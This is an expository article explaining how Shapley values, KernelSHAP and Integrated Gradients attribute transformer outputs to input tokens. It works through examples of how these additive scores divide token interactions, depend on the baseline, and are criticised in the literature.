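# Additivity and baseline dependence in Shapley and Integrated Gradients attributions for transformer models

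## What Shapley values and Integrated Gradients compute

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a score that measures how much it contributed to that output. The features may be pixels in an image, entries such as income or age in a loan application, or words and word fragments in a text. A positive score means the feature raised the output, and a negative score means the feature lowered it. The scores apply only to that input. For example, the word "cheap" may count against a hotel in one review and in its favour in another.

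People want attribution scores for different reasons. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe a lender who wants to know how much each entry influenced the decision on one applicant. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, trace part of the demand to the "right to explanation" in the European data protection regulation and the adverse-action notices required by the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Developers also use attributions to find faults in models. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, examined a model that classifies questions by the type of answer expected. They found sensible triggers, such as "how many" for a number, but also found that the name "charles" was a trigger for a yes-or-no answer.

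The same paper introduced Integrated Gradients (IG), one of the two methods covered here. The other is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made it popular for machine learning under the name SHAP. Both methods give each feature a score, and each method's scores sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a reference input, the baseline. Additivity and baseline dependence both cause problems for language models, because a transformer's output is seldom a sum of separate contributions from its tokens, and the analyst has to choose the baseline.

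### From tokens to logits

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. This gives one vector for each position in the text, and every layer adds to it.

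Attention is the step in which positions exchange information. The layer computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $u_i$ for each position $i$. Position $i$ then receives a weighted average of value vectors:

$$\text{out}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,u_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The fraction on the right is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. In models that write text from left to right, $j$ runs only over position $i$ and the positions before it.

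Each layer runs several of these attention heads in parallel, then applies a feed-forward network to each position separately. Layer normalisation keeps the vectors on a common scale. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scaling and shift. Some newer models, including Llama, leave out the subtraction. After the last layer, the model converts a final vector into logits, one for each token in its vocabulary or, in a classifier, one for each class. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

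An attribution method explains a single number, which the analyst has to choose. In classification, this is usually the logit of the predicted class. A model that generates text produces a new set of logits at every step. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes *Grad-ELLM*, which therefore scores the input tokens separately for each next-token logit and then aggregates the scores over steps.

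### The value function and the Shapley value

Shapley's theory concerns games in which any subset of the players may take part. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. A language model has no built-in way to treat a token as absent, so the analyst has to define a value function $v(S)$, which gives the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present.

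The simplest rule keeps the tokens in $S$ and puts baseline values in place of the rest:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\;x'_{N\setminus S}),$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline and $N$ the set of all $n$ tokens. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use the sentence "The sequel truly elevated the original". If $S$ holds the first, second, fifth and sixth words, the model reads the sentence with a mask token, a placeholder, where "truly" and "elevated" stood. Their output for classifiers is the logit of the predicted class; for generated answers it is the perplexity of the original answer, a measure of how improbable that answer becomes once words are missing. Mask tokens are one of several baselines in use.

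The Shapley value of token $i$ is its marginal contribution to $v$, averaged over all orders in which the tokens could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

The difference in brackets is what token $i$ adds to the output when the tokens in $S$ are already there. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the tokens of $S$ come before $i$. For three tokens, the weight is 1/3 when $i$ comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two sets $S$ that put it second.

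Two tokens are enough to do the sum by hand. Suppose that a sentiment classifier reads the phrase "superb acting" and that its logit for "positive" takes these values:

| Tokens present | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0.2 |
| "superb" | 2.2 |
| "acting" | 0.5 |
| "superb" and "acting" | 2.5 |

Adding "superb" first raises the logit from 0.2 to 2.2, and adding "acting" then raises it to 2.5. In the other order, "acting" raises the logit from 0.2 to 0.5, and "superb" then raises it to 2.5. "Superb" contributes 2.0 and "acting" 0.3 in both orders, so their averages are again 2.0 and 0.3. These sum to 2.3, the total increase in the logit from 0.2 to 2.5.

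In this example, subtracting a token's score from the full logit gives the logit without that token. For "superb", this is $2.5-2.0=0.5$, which matches the table. The subtraction works because the interaction between the two tokens is zero. The logit with both tokens, minus the two logits with one token, plus the logit with none, is $2.5-2.2-0.5+0.2=0$. The classifier therefore behaves on this phrase as an additive model, a constant plus one separate term for each token. When tokens do interact, the Shapley value splits the interaction between them, and subtracting a token's score may not give the logit without it.

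### Why exact computation fails, and what KernelSHAP does instead

The formula requires $v(S)$ for all $2^n$ subsets of $n$ tokens. Ten tokens require 1,024 runs of the model, twenty require about a million, and a hundred, a short paragraph, require about $1.3\times10^{30}$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact computation at about twenty features. Some model types, such as decision trees, allow exact shortcuts, but for a transformer the Shapley values must be estimated.

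KernelSHAP, the estimator that Lundberg and Lee proposed, rests on their observation that an explanation of this kind is itself a small model. Let $z_i$ be 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The scores then define

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i,$$

an additive surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complicated one. Lundberg and Lee showed that six earlier attribution methods share this form. One of them, LIME, finds the coefficients by regression: it masks the input in many ways, records the outputs, and fits $g$ to them with weights that its inventors had chosen by judgment. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular weighting makes the coefficients equal to the Shapley values. With $|z|$ for the number of tokens present, it is

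$$\pi(z)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}.$$

For ten tokens, a mask that leaves one token or nine has a weight of 0.1, about seventy times the weight of a mask that leaves five (0.0014). The regression therefore gives the most weight to inputs that are nearly empty or nearly complete. The weight is infinite for the empty and complete inputs, so the regression must fit both exactly. This means that $\phi_0$ must equal $v(\emptyset)$, and all the coefficients, including $\phi_0$, must sum to $v(N)$.

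In practice, KernelSHAP samples a set of masks, runs the model once on each, and fits the weighted regression to the results. It needs no access to the model's internals. Because of sampling error, two runs on the same sentence can give slightly different scores. Chen and colleagues report that the estimates converge to the true Shapley values as the sample grows, and that they converge faster if each mask is paired with its complement, which keeps exactly the tokens the mask removes.

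For "superb acting", the regression returns $g(z)=0.2+2.0z_1+0.3z_2$, which reproduces all four rows of the table. If the two words interacted, no choice of coefficients could reproduce all four rows, and the regression would return the best weighted fit.

### Integrated Gradients

IG starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. Gradients take little compute, and for a linear model the gradient times the input is a good attribution. For a neural network, this product can fail badly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though $x$ is the only input that could have moved the output from 0 to 1.

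Their remedy is to average the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input, and to multiply that average by the distance covered:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the model as a function of continuous inputs, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

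Tokens are discrete, with no straight line from one to another, so for text IG works on their embeddings. It computes a score for every number in a token's embedding, and practitioners usually add these up into one score for the token. Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero embedding as the baseline for their text models.

A computer replaces the integral by a sum over $m$ equally spaced points:

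$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral in most of their applications, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system. The number of steps does not have to grow as $2^n$ with the length of the text, which gives IG a great practical advantage over exact Shapley values. The correct total is known in advance from the outputs at the two ends of the path, so an error in the total is visible and can be reduced by taking more steps. In the flat-topped example, where the correct total is 1, five steps give 0.8 and twenty-five give 0.96.

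### Four axioms

That check works because of completeness, which means that the scores sum to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline. In the Shapley literature, this property is called efficiency. For Shapley values, it holds because the marginal contributions in any one order sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, and averaging over orders doesn't change that total. For IG, it follows from the chain rule. The rate of change of $F$ along the line is the sum over $i$ of the gradient's $i$-th component times $(x_i-x'_i)$, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives $F(x)-F(x')$.

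The additivity axiom requires that the scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each. An analyst who explains the "positive" and "negative" logits separately can therefore subtract one list of scores from the other to get the scores for the difference between the logits. The axiom is a condition on the attribution method and holds for any model, including one with interactions between tokens. It therefore does not imply that the model is additive in its tokens.

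Symmetry requires equal scores for two tokens that play interchangeable roles. For Shapley values, this means either one adds the same amount to every set that contains neither. For IG, the two features must also match each other in both the input and the baseline. The fourth axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that never changes the output, whatever the other features are.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies all four axioms for every possible $v$. IG has a comparable result. There are many paths from the baseline to the input, and each divides the same total in its own way. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the straight line is the only single path that always respects symmetry. These theorems are the main argument for both methods, but they support them less than they seem to. Shapley's theorem determines the scores only after someone has chosen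 $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi list several ways to define $v$ for the same model, show that the resulting scores differ greatly, and conclude that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless. Also, none of the four axioms requires the scores to predict what happens when a token is removed.

### The Aumann–Shapley value

IG was new to deep learning in 2017, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that its formula is the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Economists use it to divide the cost of a project among participants who demand different quantities.

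One can get from Shapley to Aumann–Shapley values by splitting each player into many small pieces. Here, each piece is a small step in one feature's change from its baseline value to its input value, and the steps of all features are shuffled together and taken one at a time. In a well-mixed shuffle, every feature has completed roughly the same fraction of its steps at any moment, so the input stays close to the straight line between $x'$ and $x$. As the steps shrink, the total contribution of feature $i$'s steps, averaged over shuffles, tends to the IG integral.

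The ordinary Shapley value also has an integral form, which Chen and colleagues set out:

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\bigl(v(G_q\cup\{i\})-v(G_q)\bigr)\,dq,$$

where $G_q$ is a random set that contains each of the other tokens with probability $q$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over such sets. Side by side, the two integrals show where the methods part. At $q=1/2$ the Shapley value averages over texts in which about half of the other tokens are fully present and the rest fully absent. At $\alpha=1/2$ IG takes the gradient at one point, where every embedding lies halfway between its baseline and its actual value.

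IG and Shapley values agree on additive models. If the classifier were a sum of one term per token at every point on the line from baseline to input, IG would also give "superb" 2.0 and "acting" 0.3. On other models the scores can differ. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, IG gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the line, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. The two approaches are also combined in practice. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes among its comparison methods a hybrid that averages gradients at points between baseline and input to approximate Shapley-style credit.

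### Fidelity and the deletion test

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation predicts the model's output when tokens are missing. A common measure is $R^2=1-\sum_S(\hat f(S)-v(S))^2\,/\,\sum_S(v(S)-\bar v)^2$, where $\hat f(S)$ is the predicted output for token subset $S$, $v(S)$ is the model's actual output, and $\bar v$ is the mean of $v(S)$ over all subsets. $R^2$ is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when they are only as accurate as predicting $\bar v$ for every subset.

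A deletion test removes tokens in order of their scores, highest first, and records how fast the output changes. A faster fall in the output gives a smaller area under its curve and indicates better scores.

Fidelity thus measures the sizes of the scores, while the deletion test measures only their order. Papers often call both "faithfulness". Butler and colleagues use the word for $R^2$, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly requires faithful scores to predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead measures faithfulness with deletion tests that remove whole sentences from the prompts of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models.

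Even for "superb acting", one measure can change while the other stays the same. Suppose we double both scores, to 4.0 and 0.6, and keep the starting value of 0.2. The deletion test still removes "superb" first, so its result is unchanged. But the scores now predict a logit of 4.8 for the full phrase, where the model gives 2.5, and $R^2$ over the four rows of the table drops from 1 to about −1.3.

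## How additive scores divide an interaction

For "superb acting", subtracting a word's score from the logit gave the logit without that word. This is guaranteed to work for every input only if the model itself is additive. Lundberg and Lee call explanations of this kind additive feature attributions, but "additive" there describes the explanation, not the model.

Completeness makes the scores add up to a fixed total, and the additivity axiom makes the method respect sums of models. For a paragraph of a hundred tokens, completeness is a single equation on a hundred scores, so it says little about any one of them. Neither property makes the model itself additive, which would mean that

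$$v(S)=c+\sum_{i\in S}a_i$$

for some constant $c$ and one fixed number $a_i$ per token. If the model has this form, token $i$ adds $a_i$ whatever other tokens are present. The average of its contributions is then $a_i$, and removing it lowers the output by $a_i$. In any other model, the contributions of some tokens vary with the tokens around them.

### Dividends

The value function can be broken into pieces, one for each set of tokens. The piece for a set $T$ is its dividend, the value that $T$ creates beyond what its smaller subsets create. For a single token, the dividend is the change in the output when that token joins an otherwise empty text. For a pair it is

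$$D(\{i,j\})=v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})+v(\emptyset),$$

which is the quantity that came to zero for "superb acting". The general formula alternates signs in the same way:

$$D(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S).$$

The dividends of all subsets of $S$, including the empty set, sum to $v(S)$. The dividends therefore contain the same information as the value function. A model is additive on a text if the dividend of every set of two or more tokens is zero.

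The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the tokens in its set:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{D(T)}{|T|}.$$

To see why, suppose the tokens arrive in random order. The dividend of $T$ enters the output when the last member of $T$ arrives, and that token's marginal contribution includes all of it. Each member of $T$ is equally likely to be last, so on average each receives $D(T)/|T|$. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) recommend that newcomers start from this formula because they find it more intuitive than the usual definition. A token's score adds its own dividend to its shares of the dividends for every larger set containing it, so the score alone doesn't show how much came from each.

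### "Not good"

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads the phrase "not good". The second column below shows its logits for "positive", and the last column is for a different, additive model.

| Tokens present | Logit $v(S)$ | Dividend | Logit of an additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| "not" and "good" | −1.5 | −3 | −1.5 |

The word "good" on its own raises the logit by 2, and "not" on its own lowers it by 0.5. If the words did not interact, the phrase's logit would be 1.5. Its actual logit is −1.5, so the dividend of the pair is −3. The Shapley value assigns half of this dividend to each word, so "good" receives $2-1.5=0.5$ and "not" receives $-0.5-1.5=-2$. The scores sum to −1.5, as completeness requires.

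If the score of 0.5 for "good" is read as a removal effect, deleting "good" should lower the logit by 0.5. Deleting it instead raises the logit by 1, from −1.5 to −0.5. The score for "not" implies that deleting "not" should raise the logit by 2. The logit does rise, but by 3.5.

In general, removing token $i$ from the full text lowers the output by the sum of all the dividends that involve it, in full. The score counts only a share of each, so the two differ by

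$$\bigl(v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\bigr)-\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{|T|}\Bigr)D(T).$$

The score omits half of a pair's dividend and nine tenths of the dividend of a ten-token set. These errors can cancel if some dividends are positive and others negative, but the axioms don't guarantee that they will.

The additive model in the last column has the same Shapley values, 0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not". In that model, deleting "good" does lower the logit by 0.5. An analyst who sees only the scores cannot tell which of the two models produced them, and so cannot tell whether deleting "good" would raise or lower the output. Infinitely many other value functions share these scores, because the dividend of the pair can be any number $t$, provided that the dividend of "good" is $0.5-t/2$ and that of "not" is $-2-t/2$.

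Two tokens can also both score zero even though each affects the output. Suppose a classifier detects negative descriptions, and the word "happy" is always present while the tokens "not" and "un" before it may be present or absent. "Happy" has a logit of 0, "not happy" and "unhappy" each have a logit of 1, and "not unhappy" has a logit of 0. This is the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when exactly one of the two tokens is present. Each token has a dividend of 1 and receives half of the pair's dividend of −2, so both scores are $1-1=0$. A classifier that ignored both tokens would produce the same scores, yet deleting either token from "not unhappy" raises the logit by 1. The axiom that a feature with no effect scores zero does not imply the converse, so a score of zero is no evidence that a token has no effect.

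### How Integrated Gradients divides the same interaction

IG takes gradients at embeddings between the baseline and the phrase, so the four logits for "not good" determine only the sum of the IG scores, which is −1.5 by completeness. A simple formula shows how IG can divide an interaction differently from the Shapley value.

Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2x_2$, with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. If either feature is at its baseline, the output is 0, so the whole output of 1 is the dividend of the pair. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. For IG, a point on the straight line has the form $(\alpha,\alpha)$. The gradient there is $2x_1x_2=2\alpha^2$ for the first feature and $x_1^2=\alpha^2$ for the second, so

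$$\mathrm{IG}_1=\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\frac{2}{3},\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\frac{1}{3}.$$

For a product $x_1^a x_2^b$ with baseline 0, the same calculation shows that IG divides the output in proportion to the exponents, giving the features fractions $a/(a+b)$ and $b/(a+b)$. For $x_1x_2$, IG and the Shapley value both give each feature half. For $x_1^{99}x_2$, IG gives the first feature 99 per cent, while the Shapley value still gives each feature half, because the two products have the same values when each feature is 0 or 1.

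IG's division carries some information that the Shapley value lacks. Near the input, raising $x_1$ by 1 per cent raises $x_1^2x_2$ by about 2 per cent, and raising $x_2$ by 1 per cent raises it by about 1 per cent, the same ratio as the IG scores. But both methods understate the effect of removing a feature. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, which is more than any of the four scores.

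### Explanations as approximations

KernelSHAP, the regression described earlier, fits an additive surrogate model to the outputs on masked inputs. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that IG also fits a linear model. In their account, every such method specifies a neighbourhood (a set of altered inputs around the one under study) and a loss (a penalty for mismatch). For KernelSHAP, the neighbourhood consists of masked inputs, and the loss is the squared difference between outputs. For IG with a zero baseline, the neighbourhood consists of the inputs $\alpha x$, with $\alpha$ uniform between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared difference between gradients with respect to the scaling. The constant that minimises the squared difference from a varying gradient is the gradient's average, so the fit returns the IG formula.

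On this account, the two methods can disagree without either being in error because they approximate the model on different inputs. Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If a surrogate fits the model closely in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least the distance between the model and the nearest surrogate of the permitted type. If the model is itself linear, that distance is zero, so the theorem does not imply any error.

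For "not good", the Shapley surrogate assigns $0.5$ to "good" and $-2$ to "not". It is exact for the empty text and the full phrase but wrong by 1.5 for each word alone, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.31 over the four rows. Raising the surrogate's constant from 0 to 0.75 makes every row wrong by 0.75 and lifts $R^2$ to 0.65. No additive model can achieve a higher $R^2$, because the four absolute errors must sum to at least 3, the size of the missing dividend. The Shapley surrogate fits less well because completeness requires it to match the empty text and the full phrase exactly.

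Han and colleagues compared explanation methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 statistics about a country. For 100 test cases, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should matter little if the method is good. When they set those features to zero, KernelSHAP, IG and three related methods did best. When they added random noise, plain gradients and a smoothed version of them did best. The ranking of the methods depended on how the test altered the input. The data were tables of continuous numbers, so the experiment does not show how large the effect is for text. Han and colleagues also point out that none of the eight methods they studied makes general changes to discrete features, where one value replaces another. For a language model, an example of such a change is replacing "good" with "great" rather than masking it.

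Enouen and Liu connect the Shapley value to generalised additive models (GAMs), which predict an output as a sum of possibly nonlinear functions, one for each feature. They prove that Shapley values can settle every hypothesis about a class of models only if the class is free of interactions. One direction of the proof follows from the dividend formula. Without interactions, each score is a single dividend, and the scores and $v(\emptyset)$ together determine every $v(S)$. With interactions, $n$ scores summarise up to $2^n-1$ dividends, so different models can have the same scores.

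From this, Enouen and Liu derive a practical check, which is to train a GAM on the same data as the complicated model. If the GAM matches the complicated model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, Shapley values are generally trustworthy on that data. If it falls well short, they should be treated with caution. On tabular data, additive models with at most pairwise terms often perform as well as any other model. In vision and language, Enouen and Liu describe the gap between additive and complicated models as extremely large, and they demonstrate it on bird photo classification. Checking whether the GAM reproduces the predictions is safer than comparing accuracy, because a neural network may rely on interactions even where an additive model would be equally accurate.

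### The argument from non-additive models

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, use the same weakness in a general argument against Shapley values. The argument starts from Shapley's uniqueness theorem, which requires all of the axioms. Dropping any one axiom allows other divisions that satisfy the rest.

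Kumar and colleagues next argue that the additivity axiom is harder to defend than the others. Symmetry and the zero score for a feature with no effect are plausible demands on any division of credit, but the meaning of the sum of two games is not especially clear. They cite a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that describes the axiom as "mathematically convenient".

The additivity axiom is useful for additive models. In a linear model with independent features, let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features outside $S$ vary at random. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then $\beta_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$, its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is what most people would mean by its contribution. Without the additivity axiom, one could instead give zero to features with no effect and divide the total equally among the others. That rule satisfies the remaining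 axioms but doesn't show which of the other features matters most.

When a model multiplies its features, $f(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_d$, and the features are independent with mean zero, the average output is zero if any feature is missing. So only the full set has a nonzero dividend, and the Shapley value divides it into $d$ equal parts, whatever the values of the features. For the input $(10,\,1,\,0.1)$, the output is 1 and every score is 1/3. The scores are equal even though adding 0.1 to the first feature raises the output to 1.01, while adding 0.1 to the last raises it to 2.

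Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are as uninformative on non-additive models as the equal division is on linear ones for someone who wants to know which changes to the data would change the prediction most.

The algebra is correct, but the product is an extreme case. Because the means are zero, every dividend except the largest vanishes, and a model with a mixture of large and small dividends would receive unequal scores. Even for the product, the equal scores correctly reflect that removing any one feature has the same effect, since setting any of the three to zero brings the output to zero. But the size of that effect is 1, not 1/3, and the scores do not predict the effects of small changes. The argument therefore refutes a particular use of the scores but does not show that they have no other use.

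### Irrelevant features with non-zero scores

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a stricter test from logic, based on minimal sufficient sets of features. The values of the features in such a set guarantee the prediction, and dropping any one feature would remove that guarantee. The paper calls a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and irrelevant otherwise.

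One of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples is a classifier with three features, each 0 or 1. When $x_1=1$, the output is $x_2$, and when $x_1=0$, the output is $x_3$. For the input $(1,0,1)$, the output is 0. The only minimal set of feature values that guarantees this output is $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva define $v(S)$ as the average output over all possible values of the features outside $S$, which is 1/2 when $S$ is empty. The resulting Shapley scores are −1/4 for $x_1$, −3/8 for $x_2$ and +1/8 for $x_3$.

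The score for $x_3$ comes entirely from orders in which it arrives before $x_1$. In these orders, $x_1$ might still be 0, so learning that $x_3=1$ raises the average output by 1/4. They make up half of all orders, so the score is 1/8. Once $x_1$ is known to be 1, $x_3$ adds nothing. The nonzero score does not violate the dummy axiom, because $x_3$ affects the output for other inputs.

Huang and Marques-Silva also report the opposite failure, in which relevant features score zero, and cases in which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones. They conclude that Shapley values are inadequate for explainability. It is easier to support the narrower conclusion that a Shapley value does not measure whether a feature was needed for a particular prediction, because it averages over situations in which the other features are unknown. Looking for minimal sufficient sets is a better way to find out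 whether a feature was needed, although Huang and Marques-Silva accept that listing all of them is difficult for complex models.

### The impossibility theorem

Scores can mislead even when a function has only one feature and therefore no interactions. Kumar and colleagues give the example $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person with $x=1$, whose output is 2, gets a score of +2. Someone hoping for a higher output might take the positive score as a reason to raise $x$ further, but the function peaks at $x=1$, so any change in $x$ lowers the output.

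Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. They consider an analyst who applies some rule to the scores to decide between two hypotheses about a model, for instance that raising a feature slightly would raise the output, or that it would lower it. One can judge the rule by adding how often it is right when the first hypothesis is true to how often it is right when the second is true, using the worst case over possible models for each. Tossing a coin, even a biased one, gives a total of 1. For any complete and linear method, including IG and SHAP, there are questions on which no rule can guarantee a total above 1.

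A pair of one-feature models shows how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

$$f_A(x)=x,\qquad f_B(x)=3x-4\max(0,\,x-0.5).$$

Both $f_A$ and $f_B$ are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in each. But at the input $f_A$ is rising with a slope of 1, while $f_B$, which peaked at $x=0.5$, is falling with a slope of −1. No rule that uses only the score can distinguish them. If a rule outputs "rising" with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ for $f_A$ and $1-p$ for $f_B$, and these always sum to 1. A model with many features can be built by adding such curves, one per feature. Each feature's score is then the change in its own curve, and the slope at the input can be anything. The preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) also uses additive models for its counterexamples, so its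 theorem does not depend on interactions.

The result holds under conditions that matter for its use:

- The method must be complete and linear, where linearity is a form of the additivity axiom. Plain gradients, for example, are not complete and fall outside the theorem.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour close to the input does not restrict its behaviour further away. Bilodeau and colleagues consider this a moderate requirement that neural networks easily meet.
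- The question must concern behaviour near the input, and the baseline must lie outside that region. If the question is what happens when one feature returns to its baseline value, the score does answer it for an additive model.
- The guarantee is for the worst case. The theorem shows that misleading models exist within the class, and does not say how common they are among models that people actually train.

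The third condition also reconciles this theorem with Enouen and Liu's, in which additive models are the safe case. In an additive model, the scores are enough to recover the output for any set of missing features, but not how the output changes when a feature changes slightly and stays present.

The second condition is the easiest to relax. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much an explanation at one point narrows down what a model might do elsewhere. If the model could be any polynomial, even the exact gradient at the input is uninformative, because for any finite set of other points and any values chosen there, some polynomial has that gradient and takes those values. The gradient is informative for functions whose gradients are bounded and change smoothly. If the slope in some direction is $s>0$ and can change at a rate of at most $\beta$, a step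 of length $\lambda$ in that direction raises the output by at least $\lambda s-\beta\lambda^2/2$, which is positive for any step shorter than $2s/\beta$. The gradient therefore guarantees an increase over a definite distance only if the analyst can limit how fast the model's slope changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues argue from their theorem that once the analyst has stated the question precisely, running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can give a better answer than a complicated attribution method. To find out what deleting "good" does to "not good", the analyst can delete it and run the classifier once. Computing the Shapley value for the same phrase takes four runs and gives the wrong sign.

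### What the scores do answer

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that a Shapley value is an average contribution, and that these criticisms wrongly treat it as a prediction about a single deletion. "Good" adds 2 when it arrives first and subtracts 1 when it arrives second, and 0.5 is the correct average of those two numbers.

Kumar and colleagues themselves set out a version of this reading. Psychologists and philosophers have observed that people usually explain an event by contrast, saying why this happened and not that. Taken together, the Shapley values can then explain why the output is $f(x)$ and not the average output or, in Merrick and Taly's version, the output on a chosen reference input. For "not good", the logit is −1.5 and not 0 because "not" pulled it down by 2 and "good" pushed it up by 0.5, on average over the two orders. Sivill and Flach (2023) make a similar concession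 in *Shapley Sets*. They consider it reasonable to divide an interaction equally to describe how much each feature contributed to the change in the output, but not to describe how the model behaves.

Kumar and colleagues doubt this defence because it isn't clear that an average over every possible contrast is a sensible summary. People pick out particular contrasts, and they tend to prefer causes that were necessary. Their example is a beetle that grows long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations at the right temperature, the temperature was necessary and neither mutation was. They see this as at odds with any additive division of the credit, but the Shapley values reflect the difference better than Kumar and colleagues suggest. If $v(S)$ is 1 when the wings grow long and 0 otherwise, the temperature receives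 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, so the necessary cause gets the most credit by far. However, the scores don't show that the beetle would still grow long wings if it lacked one of the mutations, but not if the temperature were wrong.

The defence describes the formula correctly, but an average of +2 and −1 hides the fact that the word's effect changes sign, which is the main thing to know about "good" in this phrase. The defence also fits poorly with KernelSHAP, which obtains the scores by fitting a surrogate whose purpose is to reproduce the outputs on masked inputs. Users may also read more into the scores than the defence does. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which Kaur and others observed and surveyed data scientists working with interpretability tools, including the SHAP software. Many participants did not accurately understand what the scores represented but still used them to judge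 whether a model was ready for deployment.

### Giving one score to a group

Sivill and Flach propose keeping the predictive reading by leaving interactions undivided. Their example is $f=x_1+2x_2x_3$, with input $(1,1,1)$ and independent features whose means are zero. The dividend is 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for the pair $x_2$ and $x_3$. The Shapley value splits the pair's dividend equally, so all three features get a score of 1, even though changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ has twice the effect of changing $x_1$. Their method, Shapley Sets, gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ a joint score of 2.

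The method looks for the smallest groups of features that do not interact with each other. To test two sets $A$ and $B$, it checks whether adding $A$ changes the output by the same amount with and without $B$, within a small tolerance. If the amounts differ, it searches $B$ for the features responsible and merges them with $A$. The number of tests grows roughly as $n\log n$ for $n$ features, far more slowly than the $2^n$ runs of an exact Shapley calculation. The model is additive across the resulting groups, so each group's score equals the effect of removing that group. In "not good", the two words form one group with a score of −1.5, and deleting both raises the logit by 1.5.

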